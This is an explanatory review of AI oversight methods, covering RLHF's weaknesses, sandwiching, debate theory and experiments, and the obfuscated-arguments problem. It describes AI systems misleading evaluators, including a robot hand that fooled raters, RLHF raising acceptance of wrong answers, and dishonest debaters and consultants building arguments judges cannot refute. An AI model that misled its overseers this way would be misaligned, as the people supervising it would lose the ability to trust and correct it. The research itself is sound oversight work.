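# How AI oversight ideas changed purpose as they entered NLP research: debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalization

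## What problem were these oversight methods meant to solve?

Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalization are three methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. AI safety researchers proposed debate and amplification in 2018 and weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. Researchers in machine learning and natural language processing (NLP) later took up all three, but often used them to get more right answers from language models on standard tests.

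In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier parts, hands them to AI assistants and combines the replies, and a model then learns from the result. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels and still outperforms the weaker model. In experiments, the weak model represents people and the strong model represents a future system more capable than they are. All three ideas respond to a weakness in the way companies usually train language models to behave as people want.

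### Learning from human ratings

A language model fresh from its first round of training continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model in this raw state, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produces the right name and then rambles on through the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the technique that turned such models into usable assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

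1. The contractors write examples of good answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the scores rise. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

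The contractors preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

RLHF works because judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. In an early demonstration, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips, which took the evaluator less than an hour. When the researchers instead spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, the flip was clumsier. In another task from the same post, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera. It appeared to be holding the object, so the evaluators approved. Because the researchers noticed this, they could fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

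*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem using three quantities: how good an answer really is, how a person short of time rates it, and how the reward model predicts that person would rate it. Training directly raises only the predicted rating. If people tend to approve of confident mistakes, the reward model learns the same tendency, and ratings can rise while real quality stays the same.

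Their experiment seemed to show this happening. On a reading comprehension test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it. A 2026 re-analysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on those numbers. It found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model was never given the story. With these faults fixed and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-analysis covered only one of the original three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. It also grants that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. It remains unclear how strongly ordinary RLHF brings out that incentive.

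There is firmer evidence that raters miss errors. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a study in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. They class tired or careless raters as a tractable problem with RLHF, but people's inability to judge hard tasks as a fundamental one that would require a different method. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticize other models' answers, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". It also caught more of the deliberately planted bugs than paid reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example.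 However, the critic also reported some bugs that did not exist.

Lambert explains that developers now combine RLHF at this stage of training with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a known numerical answer or a set of software tests, replaces the human rating. This helps where such a check exists, but most legal advice, research plans and long reports have none.

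### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named this problem scalable oversight and listed it among five practical research problems. It arises when an objective is impractical to check often. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. The robot could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost something, but it cannot ask every time. The same difficulty arises in training, where the real objective might be how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but the signal available at every step is something like whether any dirt is visible.

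The remedy Amodei and colleagues discussed at most length was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. As a first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes and checking whether the system learns nearly as fast as it would with all of them. Christiano and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) belongs to this line of thought. Its abstract reports using human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions and presents this as a way to reduce the cost of oversight. Amodei and colleagues also remarked that progress on semi-supervised learning would probably be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of its relevance to safety.

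The evaluator in the 2016 paper is a busy office worker who would judge correctly given a few hours. By 2022, the term "scalable oversight" had come to cover a harder case. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. More time would not be enough for this evaluator, who lacks the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one.

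Many writers do not distinguish the two meanings. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as sources of the problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credit the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems beyond the evaluator's ability, although the 2016 paper's examples concern cost. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) separates the two definitions and adds that no leading AI company has been documented using such oversight protocols in production.

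The later meaning now prevails among safety researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight as research on techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, and *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) names debate and weak-to-strong generalization as ways for a weaker supervisor to judge a stronger system. A method that halves the number of human labels counts as progress in the 2016 sense, but in the later sense it counts only if the supervisor's verdicts also become more reliable.

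In 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote that no AI system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. AI systems have since exceeded them in narrower areas. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 98% of them. Chandra and colleagues think some leading models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

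### Sandwiching

Methods for supervising systems that surpass people are hard to test, because if nobody can tell whether a system's answers are right, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is potentially more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then has to get the model to perform the task to the more capable group's standard.

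Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3. The model had learned from a lot of medical writing and a lot of uninformed chatter, and by default it imitated whichever seemed to fit the prompt. The challenge was for people with no medical training to get the good advice out of it without consulting a doctor. Doctors would only grade the outcome at the end, a check that no one will be able to provide when AI systems are better than every expert.

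The rule against using experts is easy to break. One commenter on the post worried that the exercise would be too easy, because researchers could fine-tune GPT-3 on expert medical advice. They would get a better medical model but learn nothing about supervising a system without experts. Replying to another commenter, Cotra agreed that training should use no expert data and said the post should have stressed this more. Cotra also conceded that the approach does not directly address a system that behaves well in training and turns harmful later. In response to the suspicion that the work resembled ordinary product development, Cotra accepted that commercial incentives overlapped with it, but doubted that companies would put much effort into general techniques for going beyond what human evaluators can recognize.

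Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first experiment based on this plan. They used two existing sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of some 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading the story in full. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions on their own and another 100 while chatting with an AI assistant with 52 billion parameters. They could question the assistant however they liked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

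| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, direct answer | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on both sets. Participants found their own ways to handle an unreliable model. On the stories, they asked it for a quotation and then searched for it in the text. On the exam questions, they asked separately whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for inconsistencies.

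The experiment is much looser than the proposal. The researchers did not retrain the model, and an answer key replaced the experts. The participants saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible for someone supervising a superhuman system. The researchers also left out one participant from each group, because these two scored 84% and 89% unaided and so were not less capable than the model. The exclusion follows from the logic of sandwiching, but it also removes the people the assistant was least likely to help. The results on confidence are the most relevant for oversight. On MMLU, the participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant, and only 81% of the group answers given with the maximum confidence of 99% were right. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method fit for high-stakes use. They presented it as a simple baseline and hoped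 that others would try techniques like debate in the same way.

### Benchmarks and conferences

MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks, shared sets of questions with an answer key, on which different research groups can compare their systems. Neither was made for safety research. Much of the work on them appears at conferences such as the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) meeting and its sister conference EMNLP, or at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In computer science, these conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. Researchers submit full papers, several reviewers assess each one, and the accepted papers appear in the proceedings. The conferences also publish theory, new datasets and critical analyses, but researchers who propose a new method usually support it with a table showing that it scores higher than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

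A model with a higher score is not necessarily one that people find more useful. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two large collections of public NLP tasks. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73.4% of the time, compared with 26.8% and 29.8% for the other two models.

For oversight there is a further complication, because a benchmark needs an answer key and so presupposes someone who can tell which answers are right. In a sandwiching experiment the key stands in for the experts, and the researchers hide it from the supervisor until the end, or should. In an ordinary NLP paper the key simply supplies the score. A table of accuracies can therefore serve either purpose, and one has to look at the rest of the paper to see which. Four questions help to tell them apart:

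- Who supervises whom? In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people without the relevant knowledge supervised a model that had more of it. If several copies of one model correct each other's answers, there may be no weaker supervisor at all.
- What do the researchers train or improve? It may be the supervisor's judgment, the model under supervision, or only the answer that comes out of the procedure. In the sandwiching experiment the model stayed fixed and the people's answers improved.
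- What do they measure? How often a less informed judge reaches the right verdict and how often a system's final answer is right are both accuracies, and both appear as percentages on the same benchmarks.
- What reason do they give? Some papers start from the prospect of systems that people cannot check, others from the errors of current models. The reason needs comparing with the test, because a paper can open with superhuman AI and then report only that a model got better at school mathematics.

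## What did the original debate proposal claim?

Three OpenAI researchers, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They first sorted tasks by how hard they are to supervise. For the easiest tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can show the AI system what to do. For others, such as a simulated backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognize a good performance. For the hardest tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Developers could train a second system to point out flaws, but the person might not be able to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so another system would have to criticize the criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until the person can decide. The researchers developed the idea while trying to understand amplification, which they considered closely related.

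### The rules and the reward

The simplest version has two AI debaters and five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

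Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice had instead changed her proposal to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument, leaving out matters such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers, so that it stays short enough for a person to judge. This assumes that two strong opponents will steer towards the point that decides the question.

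Both debaters may choose the true answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The reward is zero-sum, which gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies. Rewarding both for being honest would have required a definition of honesty, which the researchers did not have, and the debaters could have colluded on lies that sounded consistent.

Whether this leads to honest answers depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if it does, both debaters would tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy. They also hoped that ordinary training methods could get close to such an equilibrium.

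The proposal presented debate as a way to train a model. The judge's verdict would supply the reward, and the two debaters could be copies of one model, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. To save human time, a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts would decide most training debates. Once trained, the model could stop after step 2 and give its answer without an opponent or a judge.

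Later theory mostly ignored how debaters are trained. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that it analyzes debaters who already know how the judge decides, although real debaters would have to learn this from verdicts. They constructed problems that opposed debaters cannot learn but that cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also multiply a learner's mistakes. In some problems, the best learner makes *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* times *k* if the judge errs in *k* rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct labels, *k* wrong labels lead to little more than *k* mistakes in the long run.

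### From P to PSPACE

The theoretical support for debate came from an analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

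Without debaters, the judge answers a question *q* alone, giving the result *H*(*q*). A computer judging alone in polynomial time can answer the yes-or-no questions in the class P. "AI Safety via Debate" compares this setup to supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers.

If one AI system may offer a piece of evidence, *x*, for the judge to check, the judge can now also answer questions in NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For instance, it may be hard to find out whether a large number has a factor below some limit, but anyone given such a factor can check it with a single division. The answer is "yes" if the judge would accept some *x*, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). This setup corresponds to reinforcement learning from human ratings.

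With an opponent, Alice needs a statement *x* that makes the judge *H* accept her answer to the question *q* whatever the reply *y*, or ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Every further statement adds another "there exists" or "for every" and moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem has an alternating formula of this kind, so each has a polynomial-time judge under whom perfect play gives the right answer.

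One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers up to 2^*n*. Checking whether one number is prime takes polynomial time, but there are 2^*n* numbers to check, and the best known method still takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. Suppose she claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six:

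| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

The judge only has to confirm that Alice's figures for the two halves add up and that 9 is not prime. A list of 2^*n* numbers takes *n* challenges, so sixteen numbers take four. Bob cannot win if Alice gives the true total at the start.

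*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's work further. It proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only about log *n* bits of the question and transcript, where *n* is the length of the question. The proof still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues presented all this as an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They acknowledged that their model assumes judges who never err and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) adds that they mentioned the zero-sum game only briefly and did not formalize or analyze it. The theorem establishes what perfect play achieves under a suitable judge, but not that trained models would play perfectly or that people are suitable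 judges.

### Handwritten digits and a judge who sees six pixels

The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to guess the digit from either six or four nonzero pixels chosen at random. Two players saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing nonzero pixels, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. An image counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

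| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed to a digit | Honest player wins, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column gives the paper's headline result, but much of the gain comes from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. Without this rule, the judge chooses among all ten digits, and the liar wins whenever the choice is wrong. The judge also chooses among all ten when shown random pixels, so the version without commitment is the closer comparison. Its gain over random pixels is 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The importance of commitment fits the theory, in which a debate can be short because neither side may change its claims.

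The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. The experiment therefore approximates perfect play but does not test whether training would produce it. Because the researchers assigned the roles, it could show that honesty wins, but not that a model would learn to be honest. The players could also reveal only genuine pixels, whereas statements in a debate can be false, vague or misleading. Finally, the players knew more than the judge but did not reason better. The researchers deliberately substituted extra knowledge for better reasoning because most AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people.

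"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. It reports that lying was extremely difficult in informal games, but leaves formal tests to later work. It was unclear whether debate would work on harder questions, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a judge might have to rule on one step of a proof full of unfamiliar terms. Lying might also return during training, since debaters that had become honest could forget how to expose lies, which would make lying a winning strategy again.

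### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. A debater with unlimited computing power always knows this, but a real one may not. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this was a serious problem in practice. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

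Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

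Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. They found nothing similar for the honest debater to point out in the physics debates. They also described a general strategy in which the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

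They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a fatal flaw. This requires the argument to be either small or so robust that only many errors could make it wrong. They doubted that such arguments could justify many important decisions, and called their earlier hopes for debate "overly optimistic".

### Debaters with limited computing power

The theoretical replies drop the assumption of all-powerful debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023; presented at ICML 2024) describes a debate in which one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument. The other, Bob, points to one step he considers faulty, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs only polynomial effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgements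 stays constant however long the argument is.

In one example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call the study clearly flawed. If the second model objects, human raters look at only that study, and the first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also depart from the 2018 plan by keeping the debate running after training. No human takes part at that stage, and the user trusts the first model's answer unless the second model objects.

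The limitation is that the model must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check with enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be too long to produce even when the AI system's own computation is short. Splitting the problem into parts and exploring only some of them avoids the length, but brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

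*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims but gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into *q* smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error. Suppose that one of the *q* claims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 1/*q* chance of being false. The claim Alice picks is most likely true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/*q*, and she no longer gains much from an obfuscated argument.

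For this to work, Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the number of claims per step must stay small. An honest Alice also needs a stable argument, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose that two thirds of studies find a drug effective and the claim is that a majority do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is 4. A proof that fails if any one of its many steps is wrong is far less stable, and the protocol may reject it even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which they corrected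 by changing the definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question under the same kind of condition. In its protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on individual claims, in which case she loses, or picks a claim at random, with suitable weights, for further debate. If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support do not, so one random pick has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, Bob can object that a single error could reverse the result. With five levels of splitting and ρ equal to 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, whereas splitting into 99 claims at each level would produce about 9.5 billion final claims to check.

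They also proved that no protocol for problems split up this way can do substantially better if it can only ask human judges questions and cannot inspect how they decide. Within this model, Barnes and Christiano were right that large arguments need to be robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a second debater is necessary, since debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They show that a single untrusted system can convince a weak checker if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong. Robustness thus provides much of what Irving and colleagues had expected from the opponent.

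### What would count as success

The 2018 proposal has a person judge debates between AI systems more capable than that person. The judge does not need to become more knowledgeable as the debaters are trained. In the MNIST experiment, the researchers fixed the judge in advance because training it together with the debaters would have required the right answers, which debate is meant to do without.

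Irving and colleagues measured success by whether the honest debater won. When one debater is assigned to be honest and the other to lie, the honest debater's win rate is also the judge's accuracy. They reasoned that if honesty beat every possible lie in such an experiment, a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. They thought a debater that admitted ignorance and justified it would be acceptable, but one that misled the judge could be disastrous. They also proposed asking for the judge's opinion during the debate, since a debate is not working if every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end.

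Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to align systems stronger than people. The accuracy of the debaters' own answers mattered because developers would be less likely to use debate if it produced less capable systems, and the hope was that debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. Irving and colleagues did suggest that arguing against oneself is a good way to think, and mentioned in passing that a trained model could simulate debates to strengthen its answers.

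## Can a debate help a weaker judge find the truth?

To test debate on real arguments, researchers needed written questions that the debaters could answer and the judge could not, an imbalance like the one in the handwritten-digit experiment. The questions also needed known right answers, so that researchers could score the judge's verdicts. A group at New York University found such questions in a reading test that several of its members had built for another purpose.

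### A reading test

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* to measure how well language models understand long documents. Most of the best models at the time could process only a few hundred words at once. The dataset has 6,737 questions, most of them about science fiction stories.

The question writers read each text in full. To make sure that skimming was not enough, five people then tried each question with only 45 seconds to view the text, while others read it without a time limit. If most of the five timed readers answered incorrectly, the question went into a hard subset, which makes up half of the test. The best model answered 55.4% of all questions correctly, far fewer than people with unlimited time did.

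The QuALITY paper names news comprehension and summarization as possible applications and does not mention oversight, debate or AI safety. Yet its two groups of readers come close to what sandwiching requires, since the hurried readers cannot answer the hard questions and the careful readers can. Shared authorship also helped bring QuALITY into oversight research. Alicia Parrish and Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the paper, later ran the first debate experiments with the test, and Bowman led the sandwiching study that used it.

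### Arguments beside an open text

The first experiment gave judges arguments but no rebuttals. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have at most 500 characters and three supporting quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the text.

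Quotations helped these judges, but adding arguments to the quotations did not help further. On the questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the text alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the 91 respondents said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

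Parrish and colleagues suspected the problem was that neither side had to answer the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired writers to add counter-arguments, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the payment scheme encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, they gave wrong answers about 13 to 14% of the time in every condition.

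Both papers cite the 2018 proposal, but they start from the more immediate problem that question-answering systems often give plausible wrong answers that users cannot easily check. The experiments are nearly the same, but the first paper appeared at a workshop on learning from natural language and the second at a workshop on machine learning safety.

### Hiding the text

A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters. Partly for this reason, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) showed the judge only short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. The stories were fictional, so outside knowledge was of little use. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in each of the two possible answers.

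From then on, researchers used access to a hidden text as a substitute for superior ability. As in the digit experiment, the debaters know more than the judge but don't need to reason better. This is convenient because researchers can create a knowledge gap at will, even between equally intelligent people.

Michael and colleagues used people in every role. Their 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debating team. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

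log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability for the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said 50–50 at the start and stopped would score −1.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison to debate. The judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who must argue for one of the debate's two answers, picked at random. The consultant therefore argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultants get twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads as much as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the system has learned to sound truthful without being so.

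Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by answering 50–50. The most common cause of mistakes in consultancies (52%) was that the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, while in debates it was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence (46%). Michael and colleagues inferred that more skilled experts would improve debate and make consultancy worse.

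GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough to test this. With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. It often repeated quotations it had already given, and it was so unconvincing when defending wrong answers that judges were right more often in those cases (87%) than when it defended the right answer (74%). The comparison between people and GPT-4 is also imprecise, because the team collected data from February to August 2023 but added consultancy only in June and the AI debaters in July, and the participants changed over that time.

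### Models on both sides of the bench

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (ICML 2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues kept the hidden text and verified quotations but had language models do all the arguing. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the judges were either people or other language models. The table shows the judges' accuracy, in percent, in this study and the previous one.

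| Experts | Judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50 | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

To get stronger debaters without training them, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. This selection needs no answer key. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, and judges became more accurate, whereas judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. Khan and colleagues regard the debate trend as weak evidence for the hope behind the 2018 proposal, that the best way to win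 a debate is to tell the truth.

Human judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy. They were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

The result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell. Few disputes outside a reading test have a source text against which quotations can be checked. The debaters were also models that their developers had already trained to be honest, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that sets out to deceive.

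### A consultant who has to lie

Comparing debate with consultancy favors debate in one respect. The consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, so the judge's accuracy is the average of the two cases, and a judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time. If the consultant could instead choose which answer to defend, and chose the right one nine times out of ten, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. A debate that brings judges to 80% accuracy would be 30 points better than the first kind of consultancy but 10 points worse than the second.

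Random assignment also affects how judge accuracy changes with persuasiveness. If a consultant wins every time, the judge is right exactly 50% of the time, whatever the subject, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer in half the cases. Two equally persuasive debaters cannot both win, so this limit doesn't apply to them. Part of the drop in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found with very persuasive consultants therefore follows from the design.

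The forced consultant is still a reasonable comparison, because a deceptive system would give wrong answers where its supervisor could not notice, and its good record elsewhere would then be no protection. Michael and colleagues had this kind of adviser in mind. The comparison is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether debate improves on asking a capable model that is usually right. A better comparison for that purpose is open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, or a judge who answers without help.

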